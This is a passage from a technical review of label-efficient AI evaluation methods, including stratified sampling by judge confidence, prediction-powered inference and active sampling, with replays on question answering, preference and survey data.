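| Breast cancer | 0.975 | 40 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.812 | 4.3 | 200 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
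| Credit default | 0.811 | 4.3 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The result on MNIST is far above the factor of 2 that would save half the labels. The classifier makes 99 errors in 10,000 images, so labelling 100 images chosen uniformly at random finds one error on average, and the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the error rate. The stratified design reduces the standard error to a third of a point. A version that updated the chances as labels came in reached a factor of 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400, the latter a saving of 92%.

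MNIST has ten classes, so the classifier's best guess could be wrong more often than right on a few images, and the ceiling of 100 may not hold exactly. The industrial classifier has only two classes. If it is wrong no more than half the time in each group that its scores and strata distinguish, its factor of 6.3 is a case where choosing what to label beat the two-fold bound despite a weak source of uncertainty.

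All the factors above 2 come from classifiers that are right at least 96% of the time, where the ceiling is 25 or more, and even these factors are only a small fraction of the ceiling. The factor never exceeded 1.7 for the two classifiers that are right about 81% of the time. Breast cancer is the exception among the accurate classifiers, but its test set has only 285 cases and seven errors, and sampling by the classifier's score without strata was worse than uniform sampling. The figures may also overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried several scores, powers and strata and show representative combinations, whereas a company would have to choose one combination before it had any labels.

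A text classifier gave a more modest result. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) sorted online comments into five equal strata by the confidence of a classifier they had trained. It was wrong on 31.2% of the comments in the least confident fifth and 2.1% in the most confident. Neyman allocation based on the true error rates gives 703 of 2,000 labels to the least confident fifth. These figures imply that the classifier was wrong on about 11% of all comments, and that uniform sampling would need about 1.4 times as many labels for the same precision. The ceiling on that factor for a classifier with this error rate is about 8.

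Morikawa and colleagues mainly studied how an evaluator can find good quotas without knowing the error rates. Their method draws a plausible variance for each stratum, given the labels so far, and takes the next label from the stratum where the drawn variance implies the largest improvement. Its squared error stayed within about 8% of what was achievable with the true error rates. A simpler rule that used each stratum's observed variance directly gave 1,506 of the 2,000 labels to the least confident fifth, and its squared error was 34 times that of the ideal quotas. If the first few labels in a confident stratum include no errors, its observed variance is zero and the simpler rule stops sampling there.

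### Confidence-guided auditing of recent language models

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked language models to state the probability that each of their answers was correct. They used these probabilities only to form strata, so the estimate remains valid however overconfident the model is. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. They sorted its answers into up to five confidence bands and repeated each sampling plan 5,000 times.

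With 200 uniform labels, the standard error would be about 2.76 percentage points. Quotas proportional to the size of each band gave an error of 2.46 points, a factor of 1.26. Neyman quotas based on the true accuracies gave 2.41 points, a factor of 1.32. The ceiling on this factor for this model score is 4.1. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, a factor of 0.37, because most answers were in one or two bands and these got too few labels.

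Proportional quotas did almost as well as the ideal ones and don't require knowing the accuracies, so an evaluator would lose little by using them here. But the bands were coarse, and the top one grouped nearly certain answers with merely probable ones because it contained every answer with a stated confidence above 80%. Narrower bands might have saved more labels.

Choi and colleagues also had eight models judge each other's answers. For each of the 56 pairs, they calculated how many human labels a correction based on the judge's error rates would need, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. Only six pairs needed fewer labels than uniform sampling without a judge. The largest saving was a factor of 1.45, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, no pair saved any labels.

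These results make the judges look worse than they are, because the correction is of the Rogan–Gladen type, which wastes much of the information in the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its factor was 0.25, so using it would have quadrupled the number of labels needed. Those two figures and GPT-5.5's score imply that PPI with the best weight would have achieved a factor of about 1.2 with the same verdicts. Shifting labels towards the rejected answers would hardly have raised this factor, because the judge accepted most of GPT-5.5's wrong answers.

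## Replays of item-by-item active sampling

Active sampling works item by item, rather than sorting answers into a few confidence bands as Choi and colleagues did. Researchers have tested it in replays, which are experiments on fully labelled data where each label stays hidden until the method selects that item. The largest reported saving is over 85% of the labels, but the predictor was almost certainly not weak, and most of the saving came from its predictions, which uniform sampling can use too. Choosing items by uncertainty typically saved another 20% to 25% compared with uniform PPI, but it needed more labels than uniform PPI when the uncertainty estimates were poor.

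### Surveys, incomes and proteins

Zrnic and Candès replayed active sampling on a survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating the shares of people who approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging. They trained a model on half of the respondents to predict approval from background information such as age, education and party, and used the other half for the replay. They based each person's chance of selection on the smaller of the predicted probabilities of approval and disapproval, mixed this with uniform sampling, and tuned the mixture on the training half.

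For Californian census data, they estimated how income changes with age among people of the same sex. Income is not a 0/1 label, so here they used a second model's error predictions to guide the sampling. For the last dataset, on proteins, they used AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, to compare how often proteins with and without a certain chemical modification have a disordered structure. They expressed the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

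For each budget, they averaged the confidence interval's width over 1,000 draws and calculated how many labels each method needed to reach the same width. The last two columns below are calculated from the savings they report.

| Quantity | Saved against human labels alone | Saved against uniform PPI | Savings factor | Implied factor of uniform PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden | over 85% | about 25% | 6.7 | 5 |
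| Approval of Trump | over 70% | about 25% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Age and income | about 80% | over 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Protein disorder | over 75% | 20–25% | 4 | 3 |

These results are consistent with the two-fold bound, which covers uniform sampling with a weak judge. A survey has no graded model, but the share of people who hold the majority view can stand in for the model score. A predictor is then weak if it is right no more often than a rule that always guesses the majority view. A model given each respondent's party should easily beat that rule. The figures support this, because uniform PPI had a factor above 2 for both candidates, which no weak predictor can achieve.

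The factor of 5 for Biden is surprisingly high. If the model predicts only "approves" or "does not approve", plain PPI reaches 5 only when the model is wrong about at most roughly 5% of people. That would be remarkable accuracy for opinions predicted from background information, and Zrnic and Candès do not report how accurate the model was. Comparing with uniform PPI is a safer way to judge what choosing respondents adds, because both methods use the same predictions. A 25% saving over uniform PPI multiplies the savings factor by 1.33. Even this gain depends on the set-up, since Sfyraki and Wang found none when they reran the public code.

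The census result has a different explanation. Errors in predicted income can be very large for some people and small for others, whereas 0/1 labels limit how much the errors can vary. The sampling rule also multiplied each person's expected error by that person's influence on the estimated relationship. Someone of an unusual age affects the slope more than someone of average age, and an evaluator could sample such people more often without any predictor. The saving of over 60% is therefore a poor guide to the saving to expect when estimating a model score, where every output has the same influence.

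In a further test, Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten labelled respondents. Active sampling with this model did worse than uniform PPI. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, active sampling needed about 30% fewer labels than uniform PPI for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. It needed 40% and 45% fewer than active sampling without retraining. It follows that active sampling without retraining needed about 17% more labels than uniform PPI. A similar test on the census data, starting from 100 labelled people, gives almost the same increase.

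### Simulated raters

Angelopoulos and colleagues studied the conditions for a gain more systematically. Their simulations separate the effects of a cheap rater's average error, the variance of the trusted labels, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors fall across items. In the first set, the labels follow a normal distribution and the cheap rater's expected squared error follows a gamma distribution, so each of the three factors can change while the others stay fixed. The advantage of active sampling over human labels alone shrank as the average error grew, and disappeared when that error was large compared with the variance of the labels. Its advantage over uniform sampling depended on how much the expected error varied between items, and there was none when that error was nearly the same for every item.

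The second set uses 0/1 labels. Each item has its own probability of a wrong verdict from the judge, drawn from a beta distribution, and the simulation produces the verdict by flipping the true label with that probability. Weak judges have an error rate of at least 1 − b, which always exceeds the variance of the labels. They all fall in the part of the simulation where uniform sampling with unweighted verdicts gives no benefit. Active sampling still reduced the error substantially there, as long as the chance of a wrong verdict varied enough between items.

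The largest savings in this simulation depend on knowing which verdicts are wrong, and a weak judge cannot provide that information. In the most favourable case, the chance of a wrong verdict is 0 for some items and 1 for the rest, and the sampling rule is given these chances. The best policy is then to label every wrong verdict and no right one. Because an item's chance of being labelled cannot exceed 1, the average number of human labels per item is at least the judge's error rate. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the items, the savings factor is about 10. But an evaluator who knew which verdicts were wrong could reverse them without any human labels. Such a judge is weak only in its raw verdicts, so the simulation's largest gains are little evidence of the savings possible with a judge that remains weak after recalibration.

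### Real ratings and the gap to the ideal policy

Angelopoulos and colleagues then replayed real ratings. The sampling rule needs several quantities that an evaluator does not know in advance, such as the cheap rater's average error. They estimated these from either a related dataset or a burn-in, a first batch of 200 items that all receive the trusted label. In both cases they also recalibrated the cheap rater's scores. The burn-in labels still count towards the final estimate, but active sampling cannot save any labels during the burn-in, which uses more than a fifth of a 900-label budget.

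| Dataset | Trusted label | Cheap rater | Active compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemma 3 4B, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts | Slightly better |
| Chatbot Arena, easiest and hardest contests only | As above | As above | Clearly better |
| Attributed question answering | Human: is the answer correct and supported by its source? | 11-billion-parameter T5 model | Slightly better |
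| ImageNet photographs | Human: did the classifier name the right object? | The classifier's own confidence | About the same |
| Seahorse summaries | Human: does the source support the summary? | Fine-tuned mT5 model | Small gains from both |

The Chatbot Arena test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with sampling parameters taken from contests between other models. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, active sampling needed about 40% of the budget that trusted labels alone required, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Five points is a coarse target that needs at most about 100 trusted labels. More importantly, both raters were AI models, and the cheaper one was trained on the more expensive one's verdicts in other contests. A judge of human preferences rarely has such close training. Uniform sampling did almost as well as active sampling, so it probably reduced the budget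 by a factor near or above 2. With a weak rater, uniform sampling could get near 2 only if GPT-4 won nearly every contest.

The clear advantage for active sampling came from a dataset that Angelopoulos and colleagues had built to produce it. They kept only the quarter of the contests where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. Active sampling then matched the precision of using trusted labels alone with about half the budget. The result confirms that uneven uncertainty helps, but it doesn't show how often uncertainty is that uneven in real evaluations.

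In the ImageNet test, the only information came from the classifier being graded. A classifier is nearly always a weak judge of its own answers, although the ceilings may not hold exactly with 1,000 classes. Both sampling methods did much better than human labels alone. The classifier's confidence helped predict which answers were right, but using it to choose which photographs to label worked no better than choosing them uniformly.

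The ideal policy, which knows the cheap rater's actual error on every item, did much better than the estimated policy on ImageNet, though no judge could close the whole gap. On the Seahorse summaries, even the ideal policy gained little. This can happen when a rater's scores are close to one half, because its error is then about the same size whichever label the human gives. Better uncertainty estimates cannot fix this, so the evaluator needs a better rater.

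### What poor uncertainty costs

The failure with ten training examples was not limited to one dataset. Beyond the election survey, Li and colleagues found that plain active sampling could fall behind uniform PPI on the census data and on texts annotated by GPT-4o. All their comparisons are with uniform PPI using the same predictions, so they measure only what the choice of items adds, not how many labels a method saves compared with human labels alone.

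In one example from their paper, they simulated 7,000 items with a budget of 1,400 labels and gave the sampling rule deliberately bad error estimates, about half the true error in one region and somewhat too high elsewhere. Plain active sampling was then only as precise as uniform PPI with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13%. Their mixture of active and uniform sampling was as precise as uniform PPI with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%. When they also gave the method the location of the region with underestimated errors, the figure rose only to 1,495.

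The amount of uniform sampling to mix in has to be chosen on the assumption that the estimates of each item's error may be wrong. Li and colleagues proved that using the same estimates to set both the sampling chances and the amount of mixing always leads to no mixing, because chances proportional to the estimated errors are already the best possible if the estimates are right. They therefore optimise for the worst case over a range of possible mistakes in the estimates, and set that range by cross-validation.

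On the survey, they estimated the errors from a burn-in whose labels counted towards the budget. With a short burn-in, plain active sampling had much higher variance than uniform sampling, and the robust method stayed close to uniform. As the burn-in grew, the error estimates improved and the robust method moved towards active sampling. It was no worse than either alternative at any burn-in size. The census data showed the same pattern.

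The experiments on texts annotated by GPT-4o come closest to the case of an AI judge that reports its confidence. The tasks were to estimate the share of news articles that lean right, the share of headlines that contain misinformation, and the effect of hedging phrases on whether a request seems polite. GPT-4o stated a confidence for each answer, and Li and colleagues made each text's chance of getting a human label proportional to one minus that confidence. This often produced wide intervals because GPT-4o was often overconfident. The robust mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling, and in some cases it beat both uniform and confidence-based sampling by a large margin. Mixing therefore carries little risk, but it cannot produce a gain when the confidence does not help predict the errors.

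### Learning the sampling rule

Ma and Candès tested OPAL, their fitted sampling curve, on four odds ratios, with 500 repetitions at each budget. They report its effective sample size, which is the savings factor times the number of labels used.

| Groups and outcome | Items | Share labelled | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under and over 40: enlarged heart on a chest X-ray | 19,596 | 10–20% | OPAL nearly 3 |
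| Black and White women with breast cancer: triple-negative subtype | 746 | 20–50% | Standard active sampling about 1, OPAL higher |
| Headlines with and without words such as "expert": agreement that global warming is serious | 2,300 | 20–50% | OPAL highest |
| Proteins with and without a chemical modification: disordered structure | 9,802 | 2–20% | At least 2 for every method that used predictions |

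OPAL had the largest effective sample size in all four. For the headlines, an AI model's errors were predicted from its stated confidence. OPAL, using a sampling rule fixed in advance, did better than standard active sampling that updated its rule after every 100 labels.

The factor of nearly 3 for the X-rays is due in large part to how OPAL divides labels between the two age groups. Only a fifth of the patients were under 40, and only 14% of those had an enlarged heart, so with uniform sampling the younger group contributes almost nine tenths of the variance of the estimated log odds ratio. Giving each age group half of the labels would produce a factor of about 1.8 without any predictions. OPAL can shift labels towards the younger group, whereas the standard active method in this comparison kept the labels in proportion to group size. The predictions and the choice of individual patients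 account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Because the X-ray model's weights come from the same collection as these images, the model may have seen some of them in training, and it would then be less accurate at another hospital.

Ma and Candès acknowledge that unequal groups inflate the effective sample size of their method. In their simulation, one group has 80% of the items and the other 20%, and the outcome occurs in about half of the first group and 40% of the second. With about 2,000 labels, OPAL had an effective sample size of 3,500 (about 1.75 times the number of labels) using the true uncertainties and 2,750 (about 1.4 times) using estimated ones. Splitting the labels equally between the groups and ignoring the predictor would give 1.58 times the number of labels. In the protein data, where the groups were closer in size, OPAL was only slightly ahead of standard active sampling.

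These gains do not carry over to a model score, because a score is an average that weights every output equally, so no small group of outputs dominates the variance.

At first the 90% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, because they allowed for the items being a sample from a larger population, while Ma and Candès checked them against the value for those items alone. After a correction for this, coverage was close to 90%, except on the protein data with fewer than about 500 labels, where both active methods sometimes fell short, as did human labels alone. A company that hopes to manage with 100 or 200 labels should therefore be wary of the standard interval formula, however it chooses which items to label.

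### From these predictors to a weak judge

Only the breast cancer replay has a predictor that we can tell is weak from the reported figures. Ma and Candès trained a classifier on 186 tissue images, and it was right about 80% of the time. But 83% of the tumours in the full dataset were not triple-negative, so always answering "not triple-negative" would have been right more often. If that answer is coded as 1, b is 0.83. For estimating the overall share of such tumours, the ceiling for a weak judge would be 1.7 with uniform sampling and 4.9 with the best active sampling.

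Standard active sampling fell far short of this. Its effective sample size was about equal to the number of labels at every budget, even though Ma and Candès mixed it half and half with uniform sampling. OPAL did better, especially with more labels, but here too an equal split between the two groups of women would alone give a factor of about 1.3 at the smaller budgets. The replay therefore does not clearly show that the weak classifier's uncertainty saved labels. Because it used one small dataset and a poorly trained classifier, it is also weak evidence that a good language model with the same relative accuracy would do no better.

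The other replays mostly concern predictors that beat the majority guess, often on questions where opinion or outcome is fairly evenly divided. Frontier models that are right 90% or 95% of the time pose a different problem because the judge has to find the few wrong outputs, so a gain in one setting may not transfer to the other.

If choosing outputs by uncertainty multiplies the savings factor by 1.33, as it did for the election survey, the judge must already have a factor of 1.5 under uniform sampling to reach 2, the point at which half the labels are saved. A weak judge can have a factor of 1.5 only when b is at least 0.75, and Dorner and colleagues noted that language-model judges in earlier work rarely exceeded that value. To save more than half the labels, most weak judges would therefore need a much larger multiplier than the survey gave, which would require their uncertainty to vary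 much more between outputs. A direct test would need outputs from a model that people rate as correct at least 90% of the time, and the verdict and confidence on each output from a judge known to be less accurate than that model.

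## Replays of sampling stratified by judge score

Stratifying by the judge's score is simpler than choosing items one at a time. In the largest replay of this method, with a quarter of the outputs labelled, it saved more than half the labels for three of 19 question-answering systems. But the judge was better than weak on all 19. On the system where the judge was weakest, quotas based on its confidence did worse than equal quotas.

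### Stratified PPI

Fisch and colleagues divided the judge's scores into ten strata of equal size and gave each stratum its own weight λ. Separate weights help when a judge is more reliable in one range of scores than in another. For example, a judge may be better at confirming an answer that appears in Wikipedia than at refuting one that doesn't. Fisch and colleagues proved that in large samples, stratifying with quotas proportional to stratum size and the same weight in every stratum never gives a higher variance than ordinary PPI. The two variances are equal only if the average label and the average judge score are the same in every stratum.

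They tried setting the quotas in proportion to stratum size and by Neyman allocation. For Neyman allocation, they estimated the standard deviation of the human labels in each stratum by assuming the judge's probabilities were correct.

The replays used human ratings of machine-written summaries (Seahorse), answers with cited sources (AttributedQA) and photographs of galaxies. Fisch and colleagues report how much narrower the 95% interval was than with human labels alone, at the budgets where stratifying helped most. The savings factors below are the squared ratios of the two interval widths.

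| Dataset | Narrower with PPI | Narrower with stratified PPI | Factor, PPI | Factor, stratified PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Galaxies | 25% | 35% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

They also found that on Seahorse, 300 ratings with a judge gave about the same precision as 600 without one. This factor of 2 is higher than the 1.6 in the table, perhaps because the two figures come from different budgets. Quotas based on confidence helped most on the galaxies and only a little on the two language tasks.

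These gains don't show that a weak judge can break the two-fold bound. On AttributedQA, human raters accepted at most 71% of the answers from any system of the kind tested, which would limit a weak judge to a factor of 1.43 under uniform sampling. Ordinary PPI reached 1.6, so the judge must have been better than weak.

A further test on Chatbot Arena used Gemini Ultra as the judge and averaged ten of its answers to get both its verdict and its confidence. Stratifying helped here too, but the confidence-based quotas became less effective as the number of labels grew. Fisch and colleagues attributed this to poorly calibrated confidence, which made the quotas too extreme.

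### Separating the three gains

Stratified PPI uses the judge's scores to form the strata, correct the estimate and set the quotas. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measures what each use adds.

The preference data consist of 648 pairs of responses from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 Chatbot Arena contests involving a GPT-4 model, and 2,017 pairs from HelpSteer3. Two recent open models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3.8 27B, judged every pair in both orders. For Chatbot Arena, the study also estimated the difference between GPT-4's results against two groups of opponents, making eight settings in all.

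The other data come from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), which includes human ratings of 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems. Each answer comes with a Wikipedia passage cited by the system. The human label is 1 if most of five raters agree that the passage fully supports the answer. The judge is AutoAIS, an 11-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that the passage fully supports the answer.

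Liu and colleagues labelled a quarter of the items in each dataset, or 250 answers per system. They used ten strata per dataset. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as the four task types in HelpSteer3, they used ten strata in each group. Their baseline was the stratified average with proportional quotas and no correction.

Stratifying by judge score gave most of the gain. Without it, the squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times the reference in the preference settings and 1.48 to 2.96 times for the question-answering systems. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

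Correcting the stratified estimate with the same scores lowered the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels. Without strata, the same kind of correction lowered the error by 5% to 38% in the preference settings, and stratifying alone lowered it by 7% to 38%. The two methods use the same information, so an evaluator who has used one gains little from adding the other.

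Estimating a separate weight for each stratum, as stratified PPI does, raised the error in the preference settings by 3% to 9% when a quarter of the items were labelled. With only 5% labelled, it raised the error by 30% to 106%, because each weight was then estimated from a handful of labels.

The effect of unequal quotas varied far more. Across the 19 question-answering systems, quotas based on AutoAIS's probabilities reduced the error for 13 and increased it for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

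### Total gains on preference data

The total gain is the error of unstratified sampling divided by the error of sampling with strata and unequal quotas. It includes no correction, because a correction would hardly change the result.

| Data | Judge | Stratifying alone | Change in error from unequal quotas | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 1.62 | −7.1% | 1.75 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 1.42 | −3.0% | 1.47 |
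| AlpacaFarm | Qwen | 1.40 | +2.8% | 1.37 |
| AlpacaFarm | Mistral | 1.23 | −0.4% | 1.23 |
| Chatbot Arena, difference | Qwen | 1.16 | +2.7% | 1.13 |
| Chatbot Arena, average | Qwen | 1.16 | +3.9% | 1.12 |
| Chatbot Arena, average | Mistral | 1.07 | −0.2% | 1.07 |
| Chatbot Arena, difference | Mistral | 1.07 | +0.3% | 1.07 |

All eight factors are below 2 and would have stayed there even with the best possible quotas. Those quotas would have lowered the error by 11.1% for HelpSteer3 with Qwen, bringing the total factor to 1.82, and by at most 3.3% for AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena. The HelpSteer3 results may also look somewhat better than they should, because its makers removed pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed before releasing the data.

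These factors compare errors, and they overstate the saving in labels. The target is the average over a fixed pool of size N, so the error of a uniform sample of n labels is proportional to 1/n − 1/N. Uniform sampling can therefore reach a much smaller error with relatively few extra labels. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen, the 504 labels give the same error as about 740 uniform ones, which is 1.47 times as many. With 504 labels, a design must cut the error by a factor of 3 to save half the labels, and it can't reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of 4, because uniform sampling would by then have labelled the whole pool.

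### Question-answering systems that pass 2

The total factor in error is above 2 for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, though only barely for two of them. The total factor in labels is above 2 for only three systems. The table shows these three and five others.

The judge's accuracy for each system follows from the gain due to stratifying. Dividing b(1 − b) by that gain gives the average variance of the human labels within strata, and a judge that reports only the stratum has a soft accuracy of one minus twice that variance. AutoAIS's scores are finer than ten strata, so its soft accuracy may be slightly higher.

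| System | Model score | Soft accuracy of AutoAIS | Error factor, stratifying alone | Error factor, with unequal quotas | Label factor, 250 labels | Label factor, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 26% | 86% | 2.74 | 5.43 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Post-7 | 47% | 83% | 2.96 | 4.40 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Post-5 | 49% | 82% | 2.81 | 4.08 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| RTR-11 | 51% | 81% | 2.57 | 2.85 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
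| RTR-9 | 59% | 77% | 2.10 | 2.69 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| RTR-10 | 66% | 74% | 1.74 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| RTR + reranking | 71% | 73% | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| Post + reranking | 59% | 71% | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

A "retrieve then read" (RTR) system searches for passages and then reads them to find an answer. A "Post" system answers from memory and then looks for a supporting passage.

For RTR-2, 250 stratified labels are worth about 640 uniformly sampled ones, a factor of about 2.6. With only 50 labels, the limited pool matters less and the factor rises to 3.4. At that size, the factor exceeds 2 for eleven of the 19 systems but stays below 2 in all the preference settings.

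These results are consistent with the two-fold bound because AutoAIS is not weak for any of the 19 systems. With proportional quotas, a weak judge can't raise the factor above 2b, and AutoAIS exceeded that limit for all 19. RTR-2 can't have a weak judge, because its score of 26% is below one half. Swapping the labels, so that 1 means "not supported", would raise the score to 74%. A judge no better than that would be limited to a factor of 1.48 with proportional quotas, and AutoAIS reached 2.74.

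Most of the other systems have scores near one half, where a weak judge saves almost no labels. The high factors come from a judge that is right about 80% of the time on systems that are right about half the time.

RTR + reranking comes closest to a test of a weak judge. Its model score is 71.4%, and AutoAIS's soft accuracy is only about one point higher. With such a judge, the ceiling for active sampling is a factor of about 2.7. Stratifying gave a factor of 1.48, but the confidence-based quotas cancelled all of that gain. Quotas based on the true standard deviations would have helped, since they lowered the error by at least 7.8% for every system, but AutoAIS's scores didn't show where the human labels varied.

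### Why the quotas worked for RTR-2 and failed after reranking

In RTR-2's five lowest strata, the human labels don't vary. These strata hold 500 of the 1,000 answers, and since only 260 answers in the pool are supported, all 500 must be unsupported. Of the other 500, 52% are supported. Proportional quotas put 125 of the 250 labels on answers whose label is certain. Moving all 125 to the upper half would double the labels there to 50 per stratum of 100 answers, which would cut the error by two thirds. Using AutoAIS's probabilities to set the quotas moved enough labels to cut the error by half.

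The system's design probably explains why so many answers were easy to reject. RTR-2 finds passages by keyword search and cites the top result. Bohnet and colleagues built Post-5 and Post-7 to also cite the top search result, without checking whether it contains the answer. The top result often has little to do with the answer, and a judge can detect that with confidence.

Post + reranking retrieves 50 passages and cites the one to which AutoAIS gives the highest score. A high score may therefore mean only that AutoAIS gave one of the 50 passages too high a score. Bohnet and colleagues found that people rated the reranked passages lower than their AutoAIS scores suggested. Bohnet and colleagues did not report AutoAIS results for the reranked systems, because AutoAIS was part of those systems.

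In the top stratum for Post + reranking, AutoAIS rated all 100 answers as almost certain to be acceptable, but human raters accepted only 77. The quota rule relied on those ratings and cut the stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. Under proportional quotas, the stratum contributes about 12% of the total squared error. Cutting its quota to five raises its contribution to 78% of that same total, which accounts for about nine tenths of the 71.7% increase.

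The only other large failure was RTR + reranking, which also chooses passages by AutoAIS score. The quotas raised its error by 51%. For the remaining 17 systems, they never raised the error by more than 9.2%. Developers who train a model or select its outputs with a judge, and then use the same judge's scores to choose which outputs people check, risk the same failure, because fewer labels go to the outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

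### Less extreme quotas

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence by changing the judges' probabilities while keeping the strata and the estimator the same. Sharpening turned a probability of 0.8 into 0.94, and softening turned it into 0.67. Quotas based on the sharpened probabilities raised the error in 26 of the 27 settings. Softening lowered the error in 20, apparently mainly because it brought the quotas closer to proportional. In one preference setting, softening lowered the error even though it made the probabilities less accurate on average.

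Another result supports moderate quotas. Liu and colleagues allocated a fifth of the labels proportionally and used AutoAIS's probabilities to set quotas only for the rest. The error was then below the reference for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with 13 under purely score-based quotas, and the worst increase fell from 72% to 25%. RTR-2's error was slightly lower than under purely score-based quotas, but for RTR + reranking the mixed quotas still gave 15% more error than proportional ones.

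The evaluator can also use the first fifth of the labels as a pilot to estimate how much the judge's errors vary in each stratum. Quotas learned this way did worse than the mixed quotas above for all 19 systems, because a pilot of 50 labels puts only five in each stratum. Averaging the learned quotas with the score-based ones did better than either alone for 17 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4% against the score-based quotas. The average helped in only one of the eight preference settings.

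### Strata against item-by-item sampling

On the same data, Liu and colleagues ran two methods that use item-by-item active sampling, a version of Zrnic and Candès's method that stops at the budget and the robust method of Li, Zrnic and Candès. The first had a lower error than proportional strata for seven of the 19 systems, and the second for four. For RTR-2, their total factors in error were 3.8 and 3.3, compared with 5.4 for strata with unequal quotas.

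Choosing items by uncertainty helped the robust method, but with uniform sampling the same method was already 12% to 32% behind the stratified average. About 11 percentage points of that gap come from a pilot of 32 labels, which the method uses only to correct those 32 items, not to learn about the rest. The method also applies AutoAIS's raw scores at full weight, whereas the strata depend only on the order of the scores. The robust method used more than 250 labels in about 48% of runs, but adjusting for this didn't change the count of four.

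When Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches, choosing items by uncertainty within each stratum, the error fell for some systems and rose for others.

### Intervals and rankings

Confidence intervals could be unreliable even when error was lower. With quotas learned from a pilot, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score in only 75% to 91% of repetitions. If a stratum's few pilot labels happen to agree, the rule assigns it few more, so those pilot labels keep too much weight in the final average. The averaged quotas with the lowest error reached only 88% to 94%. Fixed quotas are safer but can also fail when strata have few labels. At 100 labels, score-based quotas for Post + reranking gave intervals that contained the true score 86% of the time.

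Score-based quotas also made it harder to identify the best of the 19 systems, even though they improved the estimates for most of them. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system ranked first in 14.2% of repetitions under score-based quotas, compared with 10.1% under proportional quotas. The best system is RTR + reranking, one of the two systems estimated least accurately under score-based quotas.

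Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that an evaluator without earlier human labels start with proportional quotas, five to ten strata and a plain stratified average. Fewer strata are better when there are few labels. On HelpSteer3 with 100 labels, ten strata per task type left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each, and five strata per type worked better.

### Strata by type of item

Strata can also be based on the kind of judgement people make. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, where 1 is perfect agreement. In her two-stage design, the judge rates everything, and then people provide more ratings for the aspects on which the judge predicts their ratings poorly.

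In her worked example, the judge rates 1,000 items in two equal strata, and its squared correlation with the human ratings is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The goal is to match the precision of 200 human ratings without a judge. This takes at least 33 ratings in the first stratum and 61 in the second, 94 in total. That reduces the number of ratings by a factor of 2.1, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the judge's predictions. By the same formula, uniform sampling would need about 101 ratings, so unequal quotas save only 7%.

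Kim calculated this saving for a range of cases, without replaying real ratings. It reached 12.9% when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, and was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. The evaluator has to know the correlations beforehand, and a pilot that overestimates them leads the evaluator to collect too few human ratings.

A saving of 12.9% multiplies the savings factor by 1.15. With that multiplier, a judge needs a savings factor of at least 1.74 under uniform sampling to get above 2. A weak judge can reach 1.74 only if the model is right at least 87% of the time.

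## Measurements of whether judges know where they err

A weak judge can save more than half the labels only if at most about 2% to 3% of its confident verdicts are wrong. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the best judge made no errors in its 131 most confident verdicts, but most of the other error rates were between 4% and 30%.

### Ignorance and disagreement

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a judge can have about an output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the judge's limited ability to predict what human readers would think, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among the readers themselves. More labels on an item reduce only the epistemic uncertainty, so Lail proposes sending experts the items where it is highest.

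To estimate the two parts, Lail asks the judge to predict how a pool of annotators would divide among the possible labels. The method counts this prediction as a certain number of human labels. A regression on real labels sets that number, called the trust, from features such as how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how closely the item resembles items that people have already labelled. The method then adds any real labels for the item itself, which gives a probability for each way the pool might split. The uncertainty about the next label, measured by entropy, is a sum:

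total uncertainty = average entropy of the possible splits + information the next label would give about the true split.

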